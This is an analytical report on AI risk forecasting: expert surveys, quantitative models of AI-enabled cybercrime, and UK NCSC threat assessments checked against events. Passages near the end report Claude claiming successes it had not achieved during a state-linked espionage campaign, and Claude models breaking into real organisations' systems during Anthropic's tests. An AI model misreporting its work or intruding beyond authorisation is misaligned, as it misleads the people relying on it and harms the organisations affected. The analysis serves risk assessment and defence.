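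Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* has a similarly split record. Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, revisits it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The essay predicted chatbots, agents, and models that write notes to themselves as they reason. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that its technical forecasts held up but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Second Thoughts reports that one of the people behind *AI 2027* admitted that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

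Forecasts of capability and harm have tended to err in opposite directions. There is less evidence on harm, with only a few cases, and a single catastrophe would change what it shows.

### Whether to correct for past underestimates

Todd gives two reasons why the forecast of progress was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd chose a rate about halfway between the old one and the new one. Todd also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it reflects similar progress to a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny.

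FrontierMath scores show how much a forecast can depend on the scale used to extrapolate. The best score was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 40.7% a year later. On a logistic scale, which is based on the S-shaped curve behind capability indexes, a straight line through those two points reaches about 91% in September 2026. The actual score was 94%. But o3 scored 24% when it was announced, and a line starting from that score reaches 55%. Both projections would have been closer than 32%, but a forecaster would still have had to choose the starting point.

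Superforecasters' habits probably made their forecasts worse. Assuming that next year will resemble this year usually works in geopolitics, but it fails when a quantity doubles every few months.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two successive surveys, to 2047. Forecasters who expect to name an earlier date next year have good reason to correct their forecasts now, because a well-made forecast does not move predictably in one direction.

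Forecasters may already have corrected for their past errors, so adjusting their new forecasts for those errors risks correcting twice. Todd adjusted for both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that within nine months LEAP's panellists had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. An assessor who then moves the panellists' new dates earlier by the size of their old error would correct for that error twice.

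It is sensible to correct a group's long-range forecasts of benchmark scores upward if its most recent forecasts were still too low. The safest correction is to plan for the capability to arrive years before the median date, rather than to announce a new median. Nothing in the record justifies raising forecasts of harm in the same way. Forecasters overestimated uplift in the laboratory and the effect of deepfakes, and the markets in Gilead's study overestimated the likelihood of technology events in general.

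### What the standing panel expects now

LEAP's most recent published wave, from June and July 2026, was about AI's benefits. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

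In the previous survey wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event occurs, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% chance overall of an event by then.

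For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the estimates were far lower and depended heavily on the speed of progress:

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Cybercrime will provide an earlier test. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026 and $87 billion in 2031, so even the rapid scenario assumes that growth slows by 2031. That may be right, since banks and victims adapt, but the experts may also be underestimating growth, as forecasters did with benchmarks.

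### Forecasts that nobody can score

The Brier score is poor at comparing forecasts of rare catastrophes. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.00001 and one of 1.5% scores 0.0002, a difference too small to notice among ordinary forecasting errors. If the annual risk stayed constant, it would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, and regulators need to know which forecast is right long before then.

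Researchers have looked for nearer events that could settle such disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people from two opposing sides worked together. One side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. Neither side moved much, and they expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap.

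Vague questions can also make forecasts seem to conflict. AInauten's *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* summarises a Delphi survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, whereas LEAP's figure was 1% or less. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, economic losses from $100 billion upwards or a global loss of privacy, so experts who agree about the future could still answer the two surveys differently.

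A precisely worded forecast question can exclude closely related events. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because both models had already been released.

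A question's wording can change what the resulting number means. LEAP once asked its panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress", would answer 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its text, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

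Forecasts can also change what they predict. If governments require screening of DNA orders after reading that it would cut the risk of an epidemic by two thirds, a decade without an epidemic could mean that the forecast was right or that the risk was never high. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of LEAP's scenarios can come true and nobody will observe what would have happened at the other speed.

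AI forecasters may make some of this work cheaper. In *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the best models did only about as well as the median member of the public. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 a team of ten bots was statistically level with ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus. An assessor could now ask such systems hundreds of narrow questions every week. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that their record comes from traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how well it carries over to conditional ones, such as how much a given safeguard would lower a risk.

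## Models that turn test results into probabilities of harm

Forecasters who give a single probability of an AI disaster have to weigh what the AI can do, who would misuse it, what would stop them and everything else at once. Quantitative risk modellers estimate these factors separately and multiply the estimates. Much of the published work applying this approach to AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in six steps.

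### From a scenario to a distribution

Modellers first choose a scenario by naming the attacker, the target and the type of attack. In a hypothetical fraud, for example, criminals pose as a company's supplier and send it a false invoice. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks, so they model only a few, chosen largely because they are common and plausible.

The modellers then split the scenario into the number of attempts, the stages each attempt must pass, and the damage a successful attempt would cause. They first estimate each of these assuming the criminals have no AI, using past records where possible. They then pick a benchmark whose tasks require similar skills, and ask experts how each estimate would change if the criminals had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

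| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 150 |
| Chance that the invoice reaches someone who can pay it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that this person believes it | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the payment passes the bank's checks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Successful frauds per year | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the probabilities is right when every stage has to succeed. If criminals can try two independent routes through a stage, that stage fails only when both routes fail. For example, suppose the invoice could also go by post, with a 0.2 chance of reaching the right person. The original route fails with probability 0.5 and the post with probability 0.8, so the first stage would succeed with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6.

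The last step combines the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the middle stage at 0.12, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The result then ranges from 1.8 to 6 frauds a year. The median answer gives three frauds, but the average is 3.5 because the high answers pull it up. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times, which produces a distribution instead of a single number.

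This distribution covers uncertainty about the yearly average, but not random variation from year to year. Even if three is the right average, about one year in 20 would have no successful fraud. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability also depends on how the event is defined. Here, a success is unlikely in any one attempt (2%) but very likely over a whole year.

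### A pilot study of one stage

Estimating the effect of AI is the step with the least data. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it for one stage of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group has to create and deploy malware. They used five tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

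The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered for every task, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The researchers told the experts that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI. For each task, the experts then estimated how often the criminals would succeed if that task were the hardest their AI could reliably solve.

Murray and colleagues report a success rate of 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and 40% to 65% with one that had mastered the benchmark. For the hardest task, none of the five experts' final answers falls between 40% and 65%. Two experts said 38%, two said 70% and one said 75%.

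The experts discussed the tasks in two separate groups before finalising their answers, so their five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five. The group with the high estimates reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about messy real attacks. An uplift trial could settle what the benchmark measures, but recruiting more experts would not.

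### Nine cyberattack scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the whole method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated estimates in the role of five invented experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers.

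In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the expected annual damage, with the largest increase in phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other reason had more to do with how the experts expressed uncertainty than with AI.

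For quantities such as damage, the study calculated the average from a range with the formula

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely loss from a false invoice is $50,000 and the range is $10,000 to $500,000. The expected damage, or average loss, is then about $118,000. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely loss but narrows the range to $30,000–$70,000, the expected damage falls to $50,000. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed wide, lopsided ranges in this way, so the two decreases are poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

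Human and simulated experts both estimated the scenario with small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If two inputs are each 70% lower, their product is 11 times smaller, so the humans' estimates of the total increase were much larger, in some cases more than ten times larger. The researchers suspect that the simulated experts underestimated the risk, but the humans may have overestimated it, as forecasters did with uplift in the laboratory.

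### Which input matters most

Doubling any input in the fraud example doubles the result, so the input that contributes most to the uncertainty is the one with the widest range relative to its size. For the middle stage, whether employees believe the invoices, the experts' highest estimate is 3.3 times the lowest. If their estimates of the number of attempts ran only from 120 to 180, a ratio of 1.5, better evidence on the middle stage would be more valuable than better evidence on attempts.

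In real cases the number of attempts may be the larger problem, because it has no upper limit. The human experts in the cyber study disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Across all nine scenarios, where most of the estimates came from simulated experts, the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Better benchmarks would therefore leave much of the uncertainty, because they mainly inform the chance of success.

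### Stages that are not independent

Suppose half of the fraudsters are skilled and half are not. The skilled ones have a 0.3 chance of fooling the employee and a 0.3 chance of getting past the bank, while the others have a 0.1 chance at each stage. The average chance at each stage is still 0.2, but the expected number of frauds is 3.75 instead of 3, because fraudsters who pass the first stage are more likely to pass the second.

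Modellers can correct for this by asking how likely each stage is to succeed if the earlier ones did. Three quarters of the attempts that fool an employee come from skilled fraudsters, so those attempts have a 0.25 chance of passing the bank's checks, and multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer. Murray and colleagues word their questions this way, but they don't model how a more successful fraud tends to attract more attackers.

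Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption rarely justified in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. For example, an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too. However, modelling every correlation between inputs is impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten inputs have 45.

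### How defenders change the answer

If the company's bank starts phoning customers before large payments, the probability of the last stage might fall from 0.2 to 0.1, which would cut frauds from three a year to 1.5. The bank would have to reduce that probability to about 0.07 to return to one fraud a year. If that reduction took six months, the year would have two frauds on average. A forecast for the year therefore depends on both how quickly and how effectively defenders respond.

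The cyber study left out defenders' responses because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. It also assumed that attackers could get round every safeguard on the AI model. Both choices push the estimates upwards.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. Most of that came from common attacks such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. They calculated that if better defences removed half of the added damage from common attacks, the total added damage would fall to $43.1 billion a year, and if they removed three quarters, it would fall to $30.7 billion.

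### When a new AI model makes the mapping obsolete

Like a prediction of uplift, a probability estimated from test scores stops rising when the benchmark saturates. Suppose the hardest task on a test corresponds to a 0.4 chance of fooling an employee. A later AI model that fools 60% of employees would still get an estimate of 0.4, and the risk model would predict six frauds instead of nine.

This happened to the cyber study within months. Its simulations, run in October 2025, used a Cybench score of 55% for the best AI. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because scores had reached about 93%, and switched to a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in six out of ten. The new test therefore already had limited room to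 measure further progress. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

Moving to a new benchmark means asking the experts again, which can take weeks or months. A new AI model can also make the scenario obsolete. If agents could run the invoice fraud without human help, the number of attempts would no longer depend on how many criminals there are. If attempts rose from 150 to 1,500, the expected number of successful frauds would rise from 3 to 30, even if no probability had changed.

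### The dispute over false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words. A claim that AI "significantly" increases risk is hard to refute, but if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and none of the increase appears, the people who built it have to explain why. To test whether an expert would notice bad inputs, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one person checking estimates for a world without AI, which can be compared with past cases.

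They cite aviation as an example of what numbers make possible. US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. They also note that the nuclear industry relies on structured expert judgement where data are scarce. Murray and colleagues add in their cyber study that both industries took decades to develop their methods.

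Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray and Papadatos, are more cautious about these comparisons. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can largely specify in advance how a system might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. The AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened, so forecasters cannot check their models against past events as insurers do with flood models. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed risk models are worthwhile when data are poor, because the detail may give a "false sense of accuracy". The models may also omit scenarios and so underestimate the total risk, which means a low total would not show that an AI system is safe.

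The critics are right that predictions about rare disasters are hard to check. Even in the fraud example, where the expected number of successes triples, about one year in five would have no more than one, so one such year would not refute the prediction. Predictions about rare epidemics are far harder to check. The argument that numerical predictions are easy to refute applies mainly to frequent crimes with good records. The long history of aviation and nuclear safety also offers limited reassurance, because a mapping from AI test results to harm can become outdated in less than a year.

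The estimate by Anterola and colleagues shows that some headline figures support only weak conclusions. It starts from $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying this input alone across that interval moves the result from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The authors chose most of the other inputs themselves. Their only strong claim is that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, a threshold taken from Californian law. But a 0.2% increase on $500 billion would already reach that threshold, and, as they acknowledge, the law applies it to a single incident, not to a year of mostly small crimes. For biological risks, they judged the evidence too thin to give a number.

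Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from the cyber study for decisions. They consider the results more useful for setting priorities, and the fraud example supports this. The bank's telephone calls halve the probability of the last stage, so they prevent half of the frauds whether the probability of the middle stage is 0.12 or 0.4. A measure that deters a third of attempts prevents only a third of the frauds, so the calls are more effective whichever expert is right.

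If a regulator tolerates at most four frauds a year, however, the experts disagree on whether the AI model passes, because their estimates run from 1.8 to 6. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes the general choice between using the upper estimate, which is more cautious, and the lower one, which avoids unnecessary regulation. Here that choice determines the result, so the regulator should make it before seeing the estimates.

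## Government assessments with a fixed end date

The link between a model's test results and real harm can go out of date in less than a year, but hospitals, banks and ministries still need advice. British officials therefore state how far into the future each assessment applies and publish new ones as the old ones age. They have published four since October 2023, one on generative AI in general and three on its use in cyberattacks.

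### What the four assessments cover

The UK government's paper of October 2023 has the widest scope. It covers crime, terrorism, political manipulation and failures of AI in critical systems, and excludes military uses. Officials based it on research, intelligence assessments, expert opinion and published material. They stopped at 2025 because fast progress, the lack of agreed measures and the breadth of the models' abilities made the implications hard to assess.

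The other three come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Tech Monitor quotes Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 paper, as saying the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. The NCSC's sources give it information about attackers that no benchmark can, but the 2024 and 2025 papers include little of the evidence behind their conclusions, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

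The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covers how AI would help attackers over the following two years. It excludes attacks on AI tools and the risks of building AI into other systems. The NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur during the period. It expected AI to help defenders too, but said more work was needed to find out how much.

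In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* added attacks on AI systems to its scope and excluded influence operations, such as disinformation campaigns. One of its main judgements, that critical systems might become more vulnerable, assumed that defences would lag behind or stay the same. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* described current trends and made projections to 2028.

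The four assessments differ in scope, so they do not repeatedly measure the same risk. The NCSC papers, for example, do not update the 2023 forecasts about political manipulation.

The end dates are also less exact than they look. "To 2025" could mean the beginning of that year or the end of it:

| Published | Stated period | Months to the start of the final year | Months to its end |
|---|---|---|---|
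| October 2023 | To 2025 | 14 | 26 |
| January 2024 | Two years, with many judgements "to 2025" | 11 | 23 |
| May 2025 | To 2027 | 20 | 32 |
| November 2026 | To 2028 | 14 | 26 |

The 2023 paper also mentions "the next 18 months", which suggests an end date of about April 2025. If task horizons double every four months, being unsure of the end date by a year means an eightfold difference in the length of tasks models can complete. The officials could easily give an exact date.

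Neither of the first two NCSC papers explains its end date. The agency replaced both before the period they covered had ended, the January 2024 paper after 15 months and the May 2025 paper after 18, so readers who followed the series always had a current assessment of the cyber threat.

### The probability yardstick

The officials express likelihood in a fixed vocabulary, which British intelligence analysts call the probability yardstick:

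| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who puts the chance at 22% has to choose between two terms. But the scale lets writer and reader give the same meaning to a word that people otherwise use loosely. "Unlikely" on this scale is close to one chance in three, which few organisations could safely ignore if the event would shut them down.

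Other people's summaries of the papers often lose the distinctions between degrees of likelihood. The NCSC judged in 2025 that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, but Tech Monitor reported that they "will likely" do so. "Almost certain" means odds of at least 19 to 1, while "likely" means odds of 3 to 1 at most. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary of the agency's 2026 review, changed "highly likely" to "likely".

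Officials also use words that aren't on the scale, such as "could" and "potential". In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, according to the Reuters story *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* in The Straits Times. That sounds like a "realistic possibility", which would be 40–50%, but listeners can't tell whether Horne meant it that way.

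### Scoring the 2023 assessment

Enough time has passed to compare the oldest paper with events:

| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Probability given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress slows down | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen |
| Open models become more capable than the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Did not happen |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen |
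| The need for physical supplies still impedes sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | Probably true |
| Risks emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certain (95–100%) | True |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | "More likely", with no range | Mostly true |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | "Will", with no range | Probably false |
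| Criminals create novel malware with AI | "Less likely", with no range | Too vague to score |
| Synthetic media make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 | "Could", with no range | Impossible to score |

The evidence that AI mainly amplified existing risks is strongest for cybercrime. NCSC (2024) described criminals using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. A year later the agency still regarded ransomware, a crime much older than generative AI, as the most pressing cyber threat, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 still began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

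Outside cybercrime, the judgement looks weaker. The 2023 list of significant risks has no entry for people in a suicidal crisis who confide in a chatbot. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week were having such conversations with ChatGPT. The officials had thought unanticipated risks were almost certain to emerge, and this is a good example, but a single surprise anywhere would have made that forecast true. It was a useful reason to keep the forecast period short, but it gave officials little help in deciding what to prepare for.

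The forecast about open models was right, but how far they lag behind commercial models matters more for safety than whether they overtake them. The UK AI Security Institute now puts the lag at four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the lag stayed at five months, open models would never overtake commercial ones, but anyone could download a model with the same dangerous capabilities as the frontier within half a year. A forecast of the lag would have shown officials how long they had to prepare.

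The officials called criminals' success with novel malware "less likely" without saying less likely than what, and they did not define "novel". Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill had used Claude to write ransomware and sell it. Someone could count that as a failure of the forecast, or argue that the ransomware was not novel because it used known techniques. The better-known LameHug malware used a language model to generate attack commands, but the forecast was about criminals, and ITPro reports that Ukrainian authorities linked LameHug to a Russian state group.

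The political forecast is the clearest miss. There was no good evidence that deepfakes decided a major election in 2024, while online fraud kept growing. Since the officials gave no measure of significance, a defender of the forecast could point to a slow loss of trust in online content, which would not be recorded as an incident. Even so, nothing published by the end of 2025 put political harm from AI on the same level as digital crime.

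No evidence can refute the statement about synthetic media, because "could" is compatible with any outcome. "A large proportion of online content" is also ambiguous. AI-made videos might account for most uploads but very few of the videos people watch.

All five judgements with a stated range turned out the way the officials leaned. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if the events were independent and each had the probability at the middle of its range, all five would turn out that way about 40% of the time. With the same probabilities, the average Brier score would be 0.04, which is good, though two of the five questions were close to certainties. If many events were called "unlikely" and none of them happened, that would count against the officials, because about three in ten should happen.

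### The assumption of no breakthrough

The NCSC's paper of January 2024 is more specific about how AI would help. The officials rated the uplift for each stage of an attack and each type of attacker:

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other states and organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
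| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On this scale, "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift". The ratings have no numbers, so nobody can say afterwards whether "moderate" was right. Still, the ratings show that the officials expected AI to help most with deception and least with moving through a network after breaking in.

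The whole forecast assumed that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, an assumption the officials wanted to keep under review. Stating it was good practice because it let readers know what would invalidate the forecast. But the paper's glossary defines transformative AI only as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as one that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. This definition is so vague that nobody could have identified the day on which the assumption failed, if it did.

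Instead, there was a series of smaller advances, including reasoning models, none of which was obviously the breakthrough the officials had in mind. An observable condition would have worked better, for example that no model could take over a particular simulated network without help.

Later tests of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the low rating for moving through a network stayed accurate for about as long as the forecast period. In the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company, Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time, but Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026, three months after the two-year forecast period ended. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten. These tests are only indirect evidence, because they measure what a model can do by itself rather than how much it helps a real attacker.

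Another assumption, which the officials presented as a finding, held up less well. They argued that advanced uses of AI would require good training data on attacks, so only well-resourced groups with that data and the expertise to use it would benefit. But AI companies built general-purpose models that were good at hacking, and attackers did not have to train them. In May 2025, the NCSC still thought that only highly capable states with good data could use AI to its full potential, but it expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. If an assessment lists the reasons for its judgements among its assumptions, readers can see which conclusions to revise when a reason turns out to be wrong.

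### Fully automated attacks and the period to 2027

The May 2025 paper calls the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely to 2027" and says skilled people would have to stay involved. Six months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so the attackers had to check its results.

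Anthropic published few details that outsiders could verify, and the percentage is its own estimate. If its account is accurate, the campaign doesn't contradict the NCSC's forecast, because people were still involved. But if people do only 10% to 20% of the work, a team limited only by its own time can run five to ten times as many operations. Full automation is therefore a poor threshold for risk, since attempts can increase greatly while the forecast remains technically correct.

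Attacks in 2026 provide similar evidence. ITPro cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The word "support" does not specify how much the agents did without help.

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than the one it had used in April. The institute gave the models a goal and network access, but no human help and no planted route to it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

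Help Net Security lists important limits of the test: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

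Whether the 2025 judgement failed depends on what counts as development. No public case up to early December 2026 clearly shows an attacker running an advanced operation from start to finish without people. But models had already carried out most of such an operation in a realistic test, so "unlikely to 2027" was out of date as a description of what AI could do before 2027 began. One outcome does not prove the probability was wrong. The NCSC was at fault only if the evidence in May 2025 already justified a higher probability, and outsiders can't see most of that evidence.

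Some of the most relevant events also fall outside the paper's categories. The NCSC writes about threat actors, and the 2023 paper defines a threat as a malicious risk involving "an actor with intent". In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during Anthropic's tests without a person directing them, so a count of attacks by criminals and states would miss these break-ins.

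The 2025 paper also contains the sentence "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of 55% to 75%. This can fit with a 30% chance of full automation. Suppose the chance of a surprise was 65%, and the chance of full automation was 40% with a surprise and 10% without one. The overall probability is then

0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30

But once the surprise has happened, the right figure is 40%, which is a "realistic possibility" on the yardstick. Readers of the original paper would still see "unlikely" until the NCSC published a new one. If the officials had given both conditional figures, readers could have updated the estimate themselves.

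### Judgements for the period to 2028

The NCSC published its latest assessment on 3 November 2026, together with its annual review. In the review, the NCSC calls it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malware to attack British critical infrastructure such as power stations, airports and hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The NCSC also judges in the review that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)).

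The article quotes Anthony Young, who runs the security company Bridewell, as saying that the two-year warning "feels generous". Young sells protection against such attacks, but his point is sound if people read "by 2028" as "in 2028". If the probability of an attack is 85% over the 26 months to the end of 2028, and the risk is the same every month, the chance of an attack within the first six months is about 35%.

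A single attack would settle the forecast, which makes it easier to score than most of the judgements from 2023. The term "AI-powered malware" will be hard to apply, though. Investigators could recognise LameHug because it used a language model as it ran, but malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot may look like any other program. The NCSC could avoid a later argument by stating now what evidence it would accept.

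Broader judgements are harder to check, even when the NCSC is nearly certain of them. In May 2025, it thought AI would almost certainly increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. According to ITPro, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. In its review for the previous year, the agency counted 429 incidents that needed support and 204 that were nationally significant.

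These falls don't refute the forecast. The numbers depend on what victims report and how the agency classifies it, and AI may have made attacks more frequent while better defences stopped more of them. A rise wouldn't have confirmed the forecast either, because it could have had other causes. To test such a judgement, the NCSC would need to choose a measure in advance and estimate how many of the incidents involved AI.

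### Assessments that expire early

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that assumptions about risk can go out of date within months. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in the same month the NCSC judged it likely that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. By November, Horne was saying that attackers could "now" find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale. His remark is compatible with the June forecast, which concerned what attackers would do rather than what they could do. But an organisation that had put off repairs because 2028 sounded distant would have misjudged its risk within five months.

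After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. This would include the NCSC's May 2025 paper, which the agency had replaced a month earlier even though the period it covered had not ended.

A cut-off date is easy to apply but only roughly indicates which analyses still hold. An analysis from 2026 that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would pass Haigh's rule, even though the next generation of models would have overturned its conclusions. Conversely, a 2025 finding that a company's staff reuse their passwords is probably still correct. It would be more reliable to record which model and test each conclusion depends on, and to reopen a conclusion only when a stronger model passes its test.

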